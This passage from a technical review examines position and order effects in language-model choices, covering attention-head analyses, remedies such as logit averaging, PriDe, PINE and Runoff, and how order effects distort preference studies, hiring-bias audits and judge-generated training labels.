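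Still, the probes may only be detecting close comparisons. A better test for information about order would be to train a probe to predict the position term itself, among pairs with similar content terms. To show that this information influences the choice, the experimenter would then have to remove the probe's direction and measure whether the position term falls.

Removing a head on ordinary prompts comes closer to showing that the model uses it, because this tests whether the model's normal answer depends on that head. But it doesn't show what the head contributes. Head a might carry the information that an option was listed first, Microsoft's ticker, or some general feature of the prompt that later components need.

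Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, shows that a head's role is easy to misread. The study examined heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on simple tasks such as arithmetic, comparison and adding clock times. Researchers often assign a head a role if removing it harms a task, a probe can decode the task from it, and restoring its output repairs the harm. Quirke added the stricter requirement that copying the head's output into a prompt for a different operation should shift the answer towards the original operation.

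Removing five heads from Qwen2.5-7B lowered the log-probability of correct answers about clock times by 1.875, and by at most 0.486 on other tasks. Restoring the leading head's normal output within the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied that head's output from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. Copying from another subtraction prompt raised the same answer by 1.338, so the head was supplying broad context rather than the operation. None of the heads that received the full test passed it.

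The full test covered only about eight of the 15 model-task combinations. A failed transfer also does not prove that the information is absent. As a check, Quirke inserted a vector already known to carry a task. It raised success from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else.

The same test would suit head a, though Quirke did not study order. As with the last token's vector, one could copy the head's output from a prompt in which the model chooses the first-listed company into a prompt about different companies, and see whether the model chooses the first-listed company there too. As a control, one could copy the output from a prompt in which the model chooses the second company. If that shifts the answer just as much towards the first, the head's output does not encode the chosen position.

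### Heads shared by several misleading cues

Heads that influence multiple-choice answers may respond to more than one kind of irrelevant information. *Many Biases, One Circuit* tested four cues that point to a wrong option: a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the option, and a worked example with the wrong label. The study ranked heads by how many of the answers changed by a cue were reversed when the head's output was replaced with its output from the prompt without the cue. It then replaced the outputs of the top eight heads together on other questions.

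In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, those eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers across the four cues. Random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. In Llama, the study had also used a few of the test cases to select the heads. In a stricter test on two of the models, the study selected the heads with three cues and tested them on the fourth. These heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the changed answers, so the cues share at least some heads. In the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads.

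The study divides the heads into readers, which mostly attend to the letter that the cue suggests, and writers, which have a strong effect on the answer but mostly attend elsewhere. A head's attention pattern was weak evidence that it affected the answer. Most readers in the three models had almost no effect when reset one at a time. Their attention also partly followed the model's answer. Even with no cue in the prompt, readers in two other models attended most to a given wrong letter on 22% to 47% of the questions where the model chose that letter, but on only 4% of the questions it answered correctly. Similarly, a head may attend to the first-listed company because the model is already about to choose it.

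In Gemma-2-2B, the study also tested whether the readers affect answers through the writers. Resetting three early readers reversed 17 of 76 changed answers, but only one when the writers' outputs were held fixed. Resetting three random heads from nearby layers reversed ten, but only three when the writers' outputs were held fixed. The writers therefore pass on signals from other heads too, so they are plausible candidates for carrying order effects.

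The study did not vary the order of the options, so it provides no evidence that these heads cause order effects. One could test this on questions without any cue by replacing each head's output with its average over the two orders, then comparing the drop in the position term with the drop when the same is done to random heads from the same layers.

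## Reducing order effects, and what each remedy costs

Switching off the attention heads that carry an order effect left about half of the position bias in place in the judge models that Mukherjee and Sitaram studied. Other remedies adjust the outputs, fit a correction across many comparisons, change how the options attend to each other, or change how the question is asked. The simplest remedy requires no access to the model's internals.

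### Averaging over both orders

The position term $p$ raises the logit difference in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other. Averaging the two logit differences therefore leaves only the content term, whatever the size or sign of $p$. In the running example, 1.8 and −0.6 average to 0.6, which gives Microsoft a probability of 0.65. With lettered options, an ordinary swap also reverses the label term, so averaging cancels it too. Averaging does not remove a built-in preference for the string "MSFT".

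Averaging probabilities does not have the same effect, as these invented cases show.

| Content | Position | Probability from averaged logits | Average of the two probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.646 | 0.606 |
| 0.6 | 5.0 | 0.646 | 0.504 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

With two options, the average of the probabilities still favours the right one, but it understates the preference, especially when the position term is large. The preference in the second row is six times as strong as the one in the third, but averaging makes it look weaker.

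This matters when someone combines many comparisons into a ranking. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that order-averaged probabilities generally do not fit a model in which each item has a single score. Suppose X beats Y by 1 logit, Y beats Z by 1, and the position term is 3 in every comparison. X should then beat Z by 2. Converted back to logits, the averaged probabilities give 0.20 for each of the first two comparisons and 0.54 for the third, whereas single scores would require the third to be 0.40.

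Averaging single verdicts loses even more. In the running example, the model picks Microsoft once and Nvidia once, which counts as a tie and hides the content term of 0.6. This happens whenever the verdict flips with the order. If a model returns only text, repeated sampling can estimate its probabilities, which can then be converted to logits. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* took this approach with GPT-3.5 Turbo, sampling 100 answers per prompt.

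Averaging over both orders of two options takes one extra pass. Four options have 24 possible orders, so studies usually average over only the four rotations (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC), which put every option in every slot once. However, rotations mostly keep the same options next to each other, so they don't cover every way order can matter.

### Dividing out a slot prior

PriDe, the method that the same paper introduced, aims for most of the benefit of rotation at little more than the cost of one pass per question. It assumes that the probability of slot $i$ is a product of two factors:

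$$P_{\text{observed}}(i)\;\propto\;P_{\text{prior}}(i)\times P_{\text{content}}(o_i)$$

Here $o_i$ is the option in slot $i$, and the prior is the model's preference for the slot and its letter, regardless of content. PriDe runs a small sample of questions, typically 5%, with the options in every rotation, and averages the log-probabilities for each slot. Because every option appears in every slot once, content contributes the same amount to each average, so the differences between slots reveal the prior. PriDe then divides the model's answer probabilities on the remaining questions by the average prior. It doesn't require the correct answers to any questions.

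With two options, the difference between the two log priors is the position term (plus the label term if the options have letters). PriDe subtracts roughly the average position term $\bar p$, leaving each pair with a position term of $p-\bar p$. If $\bar p$ is 0.9, the running example's 1.8 and −0.6 become 0.9 and 0.3, and the choice no longer flips. If $\bar p$ is 0.4, they become 1.4 and −0.2, and the choice still flips. If positive and negative position terms average to zero, PriDe changes nothing.

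The table shows changes in percentage points, averaged over 20 models. Imbalance is the standard deviation of accuracy across answer letters, where each letter's accuracy is measured on the questions for which it is the correct answer.

| Method | Passes per question | ARC imbalance | ARC accuracy | CommonsenseQA imbalance | CommonsenseQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriDe, 5% sample | 1.15–1.2 | −5.6 | +1.3 | −6.9 | +1.7 |
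| PriDe, 40% sample | 2.2–2.6 | −7.3 | +2.9 | −8.9 | +4.0 |
| All rotations | 4–5 | −8.6 | +5.7 | −11.2 | +7.9 |

PriDe with a 5% sample achieved more than 60% of the reduction in imbalance for a small fraction of the extra computation. It achieved a much smaller share of the gain in accuracy, some of which probably comes from combining several predictions rather than from removing bias. The averages also include failures, such as on MMLU, where PriDe raised the imbalance of Llama 2 70B from 4.1 to 5.7 points. A prior estimated on one subject worked reasonably well on others, though accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different. The paper recommends estimating the prior again in such cases.

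PriDe had less favourable results in later tests by Wang and colleagues, who applied it to Qwen3-8B on five datasets with ordered categories, such as sentiment ratings. With PriDe, the share of answers that changed when they reversed the categories rose by 0.7 points. Contextual calibration, an older method that estimates the bias from prompts without real content, raised that share by 3.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points.

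Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, compared eight remedies on a decision model they had fine-tuned from Qwen3-1.7B. Using a separate temperature for each slot, training on reshuffled options and applying PriDe all had little effect. Their training data already placed correct answers evenly across the slots, so the model may have had little average slot preference for PriDe to remove, while the effects specific to individual questions remained.

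Telling the model about the problem did not help either. GPT-3.5 Turbo's imbalance rose from 5.5 to 6.1 points on MMLU and from 3.3 to 3.9 on ARC when the prompt included a statement that the options were in random order and an instruction to consider them without bias.

### Fitting one order term across many comparisons

Someone who is ranking many items can estimate the order effect from the comparisons themselves. DIAL gives each item $i$ a score $s_i$ and each judge one order term $b$:

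$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(i\text{ beats }j)=s_i-s_j+a\,b$$

where $a$ is 1 if the prompt lists $i$ first and −1 if it lists $i$ second. The order term $b$ is the position term, under the assumption that it is the same for all of a judge's pairs. Fitting the scores and $b$ together gives a ranking with this term removed.

The pairs need not appear in both orders. Suppose a judge sees X before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X, once per pair. The three expected logit differences add up to

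$$(s_X-s_Y+b)+(s_Y-s_Z+b)+(s_Z-s_X+b)=3b$$

The scores cancel, leaving only the order term. DIAL assumes that a single set of scores explains all the comparisons, so this is consistent with the result in *BayesJudge* that one order is not enough without that assumption. Cai and colleagues prove exactly when a design allows the order term to be separated from the scores. Separation fails, for example, if some companies always come first and the others always second, because raising the scores of the first group would have the same effect as raising $b$.

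DIAL needs no extra passes if the comparisons already exist, so it is useful for data collected without swapping. But it relies on stronger assumptions. If the position term varies between pairs, the fit removes only the part that all pairs share, and if the judge's preferences are circular, no set of scores can describe them. Cai and colleagues also stress that a judge without an order effect can still disagree with people, so DIAL has a second stage that adjusts the scores using a limited number of human comparisons. For their experiments, they collected more than 410,000 judgments in both orders from 21 models.

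### Suppressing components inside the model

*UniBias* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) edits the model instead of its outputs. It sets to zero the attention heads and MLP value vectors that strongly promote the answer labels, favour some labels over others, and make a contribution that varies little from one question to the next. To choose thresholds for these criteria, it tries many combinations on 20 labelled examples per class, or about twice as many unlabelled ones, and keeps the combination that gives the most even average logits across labels. After this search, the model runs at its normal speed.

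Across 12 datasets, most of them text classification, average accuracy rose from 67.1% to 70.5% for Llama 2 7B and from 72.5% to 75.5% for the 13B version. On lettered questions, the 7B model gained 1.2 points on ARC and 3.1 on MMLU, while the 13B model gained at most 0.3. Almost all of the 7B model's gain on these two benchmarks came from removing attention heads. Removing only the MLP vectors added less than a point, although Li and Gao had traced GPT-2's preference for "A" mainly to MLPs.

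One of the heads that Zhou and colleagues found in Llama 2 7B favoured the first option on ARC even after they changed the order of the options. However, they measured accuracy rather than how often answers flip, so it is unknown how removing such heads changes order effects. The third criterion also limits what UniBias can find. If the answers are letters, a head that favours the first slot always promotes "A", so its contribution looks constant. If the answers are tickers, the same head promotes MSFT in one order and NVDA in the other, so its contribution varies and UniBias would probably miss it.

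Removing the same set of heads for every task worked somewhat less well than searching for a separate set for each. Accuracy across six datasets averaged 74.0% with the common set, 74.8% with separate sets, and 70.8% for the original model. This edit doesn't require knowing the correct answers, whereas Li and Gao's appears to.

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, change even less. They look for a single dimension of the residual stream whose value rises or falls steadily along the prompt, so that it acts as a record of position. Their procedure has four steps:

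1. Average the residual stream over 2,000 random strings, and keep the dimensions that change steadily with position in more than a quarter of the layers.
2. Select the ten smoothest.
3. Try each on 100 retrieval examples, and keep the one that gives the lowest prediction error.
4. Multiply that dimension by 0.5, 0, −0.5 or −1, whichever works best, but only where it affects the last token's attention.

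The method improved performance by up to 15.2% on tests that require a model to find information in the middle of a long prompt. The restriction in the last step matters because scaling the dimension in every layer or module made the models unstable. Yu and colleagues did not test choices between equally plausible options. They also ignored the first 30 tokens and smoothed the values over windows of 100, so it is unclear whether the dimension distinguishes two company names a few tokens apart.

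Correcting attention weights for position gave mixed results in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study carried out largely by an automated research system. To help a model find the one document that contains an answer, an existing method moves the documents that receive the most attention to the end of the prompt, and repeats this five times. The study tested whether one round would be enough if a position curve was subtracted or divided out of the attention weights. The correction changed nothing for one Llama 2 model. For another, it raised accuracy from 47.2% to 55.8%, while five uncorrected rounds reached 70.7%. The gain may be overstated, because the study tuned the correction on its test questions.

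### Letting the options attend to each other

PINE, by Wang and colleagues, removes both of the sources that can make order matter, the causal mask and the position encoding. For the investment question, it works as follows:

1. It changes the mask so that Microsoft's tokens can attend to Nvidia's and the reverse, whichever comes first. Within each name, tokens still see only earlier ones.
2. When one option attends to others, PINE computes the attention weights without position encoding. It adds up the weights on each other option and divides by that option's length. Without this division, longer options would gain an advantage.
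3. It assigns new positions. The option doing the attending counts as the last in the list, and the others line up before it, with the most important one closest. For tokens after the list, such as the last token of the prompt, PINE sorts all the options this way.
4. It computes attention with the new positions, and repeats the procedure in every head and layer.

The proof that PINE is order-invariant proceeds layer by layer. The token embeddings don't depend on the order of the options. If the vectors entering a layer don't depend on it either, then neither do the importance scores, the new positions or the layer's output. PINE still uses position encoding, but the model's attention determines the positions. The guarantee covers moving whole options, so if the labels "A" and "B" move with their options, a preference for "A" remains.

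Wang and colleagues tested PINE on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses. The table gives accuracy in percent on the reasoning questions. I added the average of the two fixed orders to their figures.

| Model | Better response first | Better response second | Average of the two | Shuffled order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 43.3 | 57.2 | 50.3 | 48.4 | 60.1 |
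| Qwen1.5 4B | 42.8 | 62.3 | 52.6 | 54.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 62.1 | 54.3 | 58.2 | 59.3 | 63.0 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 78.3 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 66.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |

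Wang and colleagues report that PINE improves accuracy by 8 to 10 points in most cases over the shuffled order. But shuffled accuracy should be about halfway between the accuracies for the two fixed orders, and for four models it is lower than both. Compared with the average of the fixed orders, PINE raised accuracy by roughly 4 to 10 points for six models, made little difference for two, and lowered it by about 7 points for Qwen1.5 72B. On the full benchmark, the reported gains over the shuffled order were smaller, between 0.6 and 5.1 points, and Qwen1.5 72B lost 1.1.

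PINE also did better than averaging over both orders in the two models on which Wang and colleagues compared them. On reasoning questions, Llama 3 8B scored 73.4% with PINE and 69.0% with averaging, while Qwen1.5 7B scored 63.0% with PINE and 58.2% with averaging. On the full benchmark, PINE led by less than a percentage point. Judging pairs with PINE took about twice as long as a normal run, which is no faster than running both orders. Questions with 20 documents took about eight times as long as a normal run. PINE also requires access to the model's attention code.

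A design that needs less computation blocks attention between the options and gives them all the same positions. This also guarantees order invariance, but the model must process each option without information from the others. On RewardBench, this design scored 61.7% for Llama 3 8B and 55.2% for Qwen1.5 7B, below the shuffled baselines of 64.8% and 60.9%. Liu and colleagues had better results with the same idea, which they call tree attention. It lowered their decision model's average accuracy by 1.1 points when applied without retraining, and a model trained with it matched the original. Their tasks included school-style questions and sorting customer requests into categories. Judging each option separately may reduce accuracy less on these tasks than on comparisons of two long responses.

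### Shortlisting the options before comparing them

Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, change how they prompt the model. They first measured how often shuffling the options changes the answer as the list grows, using tasks with up to 20 categories. The table gives average flip rates for Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B on two datasets. Runoff is their own method.

| Options | One listing | Average over rotations | Runoff |
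|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 5.7% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 8.5% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| 12 | 10.6% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 14.4% | 8.0% | 0.0% |

The 0.3% for rotations with two options is presumably numerical error, since two rotations cover both possible orders. With more options, rotations cover only some of the orders, so a shuffle can change which orders are averaged, and therefore the answer.

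To see which options the flips involved, Huang and colleagues also showed the models each option alone and asked whether it was correct, which gave scores that can't depend on order. With 20 options, at least one of the two answers in a flip was among the three highest-scoring options in over 90% of cases. Order therefore mostly affects which of a few highly ranked options the model picks. Flips were also more common when no option clearly led in the separate scores. For Qwen3-8B, the flip rate was above a third when the leading option had less than 80% of the total probability, and 7% when it had at least 99.9%. In both cases, the model appeared confident when the options were listed together as usual.

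The order of the low-ranked options also affects the answer. Huang and colleagues changed 14.0% of Qwen3-8B's answers by rearranging only the top three options, and 15.3% by leaving those three in place and rearranging only the others. A fixed preference for slots or letters cannot explain the second result, because the top three options kept their slots and letters. This is direct evidence against PriDe's assumption that slot and content contribute separately.

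Runoff uses the separate scores to shortlist at least three options, and enough to cover 99% of the probability. It ranks them by score, lists them in every rotation of that ranking, and averages the log-probabilities. No step uses the original order, so that order cannot affect the answer unless the model responds differently to identical requests. Two commercial decision models, Jev 1.13 and Mercury Decide, did respond inconsistently, and their answers still flipped on about 1% of questions.

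With 20 options and a shortlist of four, Runoff processes $20+4^2=36$ option texts, compared with $20^2=400$ for all rotations. On one 20-option dataset, Qwen3-8B took 77 milliseconds per question with Runoff and 308 with rotation. With three to six options, Runoff was slightly slower than rotation. Its main weakness is that the shortlist can leave out the correct answer. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult ten-option questions, Runoff scored 1.5 points lower than rotation with Qwen3-8B and 3.1 points lower with Gemma 4 12B.

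### When an internal remedy is worth more than a second run

For a choice between two options, few remedies do better than running both orders and averaging the logits. This removes each pair's own position term and doesn't require access to the model's weights. Runoff offers no advantage here, because it would shortlist both options and also run both orders.

The second run is often unnecessary too. Since $d_2=d_1-2p$, a swap can flip the choice only if $d_1$ is smaller in absolute value than twice the position term. If position terms in a representative sample never exceed 1.5 in absolute value, only comparisons with a $d_1$ between −3 and 3 need a second run. Skipping the second run for the rest preserves the choice but doesn't give the exact strength of the preference.

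Suppressing attention heads avoids the need to run each comparison in both orders, but requires a search for the right heads first. Removing each of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads in turn, on 100 pairs in both orders, takes 204,800 passes. The search would save more passes than it used only after about 200,000 comparisons, and the edited model would probably still have part of its order effect. Attribution scores could narrow the search but might miss heads that act indirectly.

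The search may also have to be repeated for each model. In their sentiment study, Wang and colleagues tuned prompt settings to reduce flips in Qwen3-8B, then applied the same settings to other models. Gemma3-12B's flip rate was 2.9 points lower than Qwen3-8B's under the original settings, but 2.9 points higher under the tuned ones.

Any remedy should be tested on comparisons that weren't used to choose it. Flips and accuracy should be measured separately, because *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) found that order sensitivity can fall without a gain in accuracy. Longer lists also need to be tested in more than two orders. In *Maya a1* (2026), two random orders revealed only 48% of the unstable questions with 12 options, while four revealed 82%.

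An internal remedy is worth considering when the list is too long for rotations, when the output is free text that can't be averaged, or when the same model must make hundreds of thousands of similar choices with only one pass for each. For long lists, Runoff is worth trying first because it needs no access to the weights. An edit to heads or dimensions should replace the second run only if, on new pairs, it shrinks the position term much more than the content term and leaves a flip rate low enough for the application.

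## What order effects imply for claims about bias and preference

If a model's choice changes when the options swap places, its choice in one order alone is poor evidence of what it prefers. Order may not usually decide the choice, though. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (July 2026) measured how often it does when models choose between two investment portfolios. The prompts gave each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The study gave seven open models every pair in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same slot both times, which meant that position decided the choice.

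In some pairs, one portfolio was plainly better, with a higher return and less risk. In others, the higher return came with more risk. In a third set, both portfolios had the same utility according to a formula fitted to the model's own preferences. The table shows the percentage of choices determined by position.

| Model | One plainly better | Trade-off | Equal utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0 | 16.1 | 38.9 |
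| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | 20.0 | 52.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 35.6 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0 | 9.4 | 43.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 18.3 | 26.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 14.4 | 37.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0 | 15.0 | 58.9 |
| All models | 0.0 | 14.0 | 42.0 |

The average size of the content term was 6.1 in the first set, 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. Position determined fewer than half of the choices between portfolios that the formula rated as equal, evidently because the models still had some preference between them.

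According to the paper's main text, position matters only when the two portfolios are identical, and so has no economic consequence. These figures, from its appendix, contradict that. In the trade-offs, position determined about one choice in seven, and in those cases a user would have received a different investment if the prompt had listed the portfolios in the opposite order.

### Tie-breaker or override

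These results suggest that order acts as a tie-breaker, but a constant term favouring one slot would produce the same pattern, because it would often outweigh a content term of 1.8 and rarely outweigh one of 6.

The study's test with two identical portfolios helps to tell these explanations apart. It measures how evenly a model splits its probability between the two, and this index can be converted into a position term. For Qwen3-14B, the average size of that term was at least 7.7, compared with an average position term of 1.4 on trade-offs. For Gemma 4 31B, it was over 10, compared with −0.6. Position terms that large on ordinary trade-offs would have fixed far more than 16% of Qwen's choices and 4% of Gemma's. Order therefore seems to affect these two models much more when nothing else distinguishes the options. Llama 3.1 8B leaned only slightly on identical portfolios, with a position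 term of about 0.3.

Order can also override a model's preference. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) call this distortion, as opposed to tie-breaking. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose between two paint colours for a child's room, using one pair of colours from each of four quality levels. At temperature zero, every model chose the same slot at least 98% of the time at every level, as if it were indifferent between the colours. At temperature 1, which lets less likely answers appear, eight of the 12 combinations of model and quality level showed a significant preference for one colour.

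Many of these preferences may have been weak. Yin and colleagues also chose pairs in which neither colour won consistently, so their results show that overrides happen but not how common they are. Some judge models have much larger position terms. The estimate for Claude Haiku 4.5 on pairs of summaries is −4.7, which is enough to reverse a preference that would otherwise give one summary a 99% chance of winning.

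Order effects in long lists are harder to interpret. *Overwhelmed by Choice* found that models' choices moved towards the front as the list grew, although the correct answers were spread evenly. Order made these models miss correct answers, but a longer list also contains more options that a model can barely tell apart, so some of the shift could still be tie-breaking.

Asking a model for reasons first does not reliably increase the influence of content relative to position. When four models in the portfolio study explained their reasoning before choosing, the average position term grew in size in all of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rose about 15-fold, from 0.17 to 2.63, while the weight on expected return rose only about fivefold.

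### Whether a model that flips has a preference

Yin and colleagues divide preferences into three kinds, which correspond closely to the content and position terms:

- A robust preference survives the swap, because the content term is larger than the position term.
- A fragile preference is real but flips, because the content term is smaller than the position term.
- Under indifference, the content term is zero and only order separates the options.

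On this view, a model that changes its answer when the options are swapped may well have a preference, and averaging the logits over both orders recovers it. When the logits aren't available, Yin and colleagues recommend sampling many answers at a higher temperature, because at temperature zero a fragile preference looks the same as indifference.

The portfolio study supports this view for simple choices. After the study averaged out the position term, if one of the seven open models preferred portfolio A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C in 96% to 100% of cases. A formula using only return and risk explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the models' logit differences.

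The strength of these preferences was less stable. In Gemma 4 31B, adding a third portfolio that was worse than both originals changed the logit difference between them by at least 2.7 on average, though it should not have affected the comparison. A content term measured on a pair may therefore change when the same two options appear in a longer list.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, from September 2026, challenges the idea that there is a single preference to recover. Seven open models compared 50 items on each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which US city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. If each item had one score and the only other influence were random noise, then whenever X usually beat Y and Y usually beat Z, X would have to beat Z at least as often as X beat Y and at least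 as often as Y beat Z.

In nearly all combinations of model and task, the models broke this condition more often than sampling noise could explain. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

The paper's explanation is that a model draws on several rankings, each internally consistent. Suppose a model uses the rankings X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, each a third of the time. Then X beats Y in two thirds of the answers, Y beats Z in two thirds, and Z beats X in two thirds. Averaging over both presentation orders would not remove this cycle, because presentation order did not cause it.

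Mixtures of up to five rankings often predicted comparisons left out of the fit better than a single ranking did. The gains were largest for the sacrifice and half-life tasks and small or absent for the other two. In nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, one ranking received almost all the weight. One ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B on every task except jokes.

Several rankings do not necessarily mean several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks more like confusion about a fact than a difference in values. The paper also acknowledges that correlated noise could resemble a mixture of rankings, and that it has no independent evidence, such as from the models' activations, that the rankings exist inside the models.

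The study's controls for order are also incomplete. It repeated the test with the order held fixed, which leaves the position term in the data. Suppose X, Y and Z have scores of 1, 0 and 0.5, the position term adds 1 for the option listed first, and the prompts list X before Y, Y before Z, and X before Z. The logit differences are then 2, 0.5 and 1.5. X's margin over Z is smaller than its margin over Y, which violates the condition even though each item has a single score.

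Averaging the probabilities over both orders solves this problem only if the position term is the same for every pair. Order effects that vary between pairs could explain some of the violations. They could not explain a full cycle of preferences in data that cover both orders equally, because the average probability is still higher for the option with the higher content term. Averaging therefore recovers a preference for each pair, but those preferences may not form a single ranking.

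Even where choices are systematic, a model's account of them may be wrong. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, gave four model families choices between options that each had four attributes, such as a drug's safety and efficacy, and put every option in both positions. A formula with one weight per attribute predicted 80% of new choices. The attribute that a model named as most important matched the one that counted most in the formula only 61% of the time. Even if a model's stated reason for choosing Microsoft is its growth prospects, it may have chosen Microsoft because the prompt listed it first.

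### How a fixed order distorts an audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a hiring model favours applicants from group G over those from group H. The auditor writes pairs of equally good résumés, gives one résumé in each pair a name associated with G and the other a name associated with H, and always lists the G applicant first. The table shows the results for four invented models. The group term is the content term in favour of G.

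| Model | Position term | Group term | G chosen when listed first | G chosen when listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 77% | 23% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| 3 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 69% | 17% | 43% |
| 4 | 5.0 | −0.4 | 99% | 0.4% | 50% |

The auditor sees only the column where G is listed first. Models 1 and 2 look equally biased, though model 1 has no preference between the groups. Model 3 appears to favour G but disfavours it. Running both orders corrects these errors, although for model 4 averaging the logits would recover the group term of −0.4 and averaging the probabilities would not.

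Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave models pairs of sentences from CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark on stereotypes, and asked whether sentence 1 was more stereotypical than sentence 2. Qwen3.5-9B answered "yes" almost every time, so it identified the more stereotypical sentence with probability 1.000 when that sentence came first and 0.005 when it came second. Qwen3.5-0.8B almost always answered "no", so it identified the more stereotypical sentence almost only when that sentence came second. Averaged over the two orders, both models' probabilities were close to 0.5.

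For gpt-oss-20B, the figures were 0.826 and 0.807, so its answers depended on the sentences and hardly on their order. Mozo Quesada and colleagues interpret this as endorsement of stereotypes. But the model was asked which sentence is more stereotypical, and a model that can identify stereotypes without endorsing them would give the same answers. If a model's answers stay the same when the sentences are swapped, order doesn't explain them, but the question may still not measure bias.

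Order effects also appear in hiring choices. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that the order of the candidates markedly changed how likely GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were to select each one. Yin and colleagues compared the size of this effect with the size of the gender effect. They paired résumés of similar quality for four professions and tested every combination of candidate order and assignment of male and female names.

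At temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman in 54.8% of mixed-gender pairs and the candidate in the favoured slot in 92.8%. These figures imply that it chose the woman about 98% of the time when she had the favoured slot and 12% of the time when the man had it. An audit that always put women in the same slot could have reported a strong bias for or against them, depending on the slot. Order also had a larger effect than gender in Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. These results may not hold for newer models, or for candidates of clearly different quality, since Yin and colleagues deliberately used closely matched résumés.

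Llama 3 8B favoured the first candidate when both résumés came from the top two of four quality levels, and the second when both came from the bottom two. If an audit always listed G first, this model would appear to favour G among strong applicants and H among weak ones. An auditor might look for a social explanation of a pattern that comes entirely from the order of the résumés.

A preference for a particular name can also look like a preference for a group if a test uses only one name per group. Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 64% of 128 comparisons, although Yin and colleagues had selected both names to avoid differences in race or ethnicity. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* includes a version that replaces the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", which removes the gender cue but can introduce label bias.

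An audit of more than two groups can rotate them through the answer positions. *CCD-Bench* (2025), which tests models' preferences among ten cultural clusters, placed each cluster in each position almost equally often. Position had little effect on which cluster the models chose. The effect was largest for Eastern Europe and the Middle East, which the models seldom chose.

A balanced audit estimates the average over all orders, but an employer's software will use one particular order. If the software lists applicants alphabetically and surnames in one group tend to come earlier in the alphabet, an order effect will produce different outcomes for the groups even in a model whose group term is zero. An audit of the deployed system therefore also needs to test the order the software uses.

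### When verdicts become training labels

Developers use judge models' verdicts to train other models, directly as a reward or as labels for training a reward model. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, found that the judges favoured the first answer for every criterion and language. Depending on the criterion, only 62% to 70% of verdicts stayed the same when the two answers swapped places.

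If a developer randomises the order and records one verdict per pair, the order effect mostly adds noise to the labels. A fixed order is worse. If the developer always lists the new model's answer first, a judge with a primacy effect will favour that model's answers. A reward model trained on these verdicts isn't given the order, so it will learn to reward features of the new model's answers, such as their length or tone.

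Scoring one answer at a time does not avoid order effects if the judge chooses the score from a list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* had six open judges score four answers per prompt on a five-point scale. For each answer, it compared the average score over ten balanced orders of the scale with the average over ten runs in the usual order. The top-ranked answer differed between the two averages on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. A system that trains on each prompt's top-ranked answer would have selected a different one in those cases.

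Some of these changes in winner may come from ties. At temperature zero, ten runs in the same order give nearly identical whole-number scores, so several candidates can share first place. Averaging over different orders gives fractional scores that break these ties. This could explain why GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the weakest average position bias, still had a different winner on 21% to 38% of prompts. Comparing two separate sets of balanced orders would show how often the top candidate changes even when the orders don't differ systematically.

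The paper also found an order effect among the criteria. When one prompt asked for scores on several criteria, such as coherence and relevance, moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by up to 0.8 points. Balancing the order of the scores may not remove this effect.

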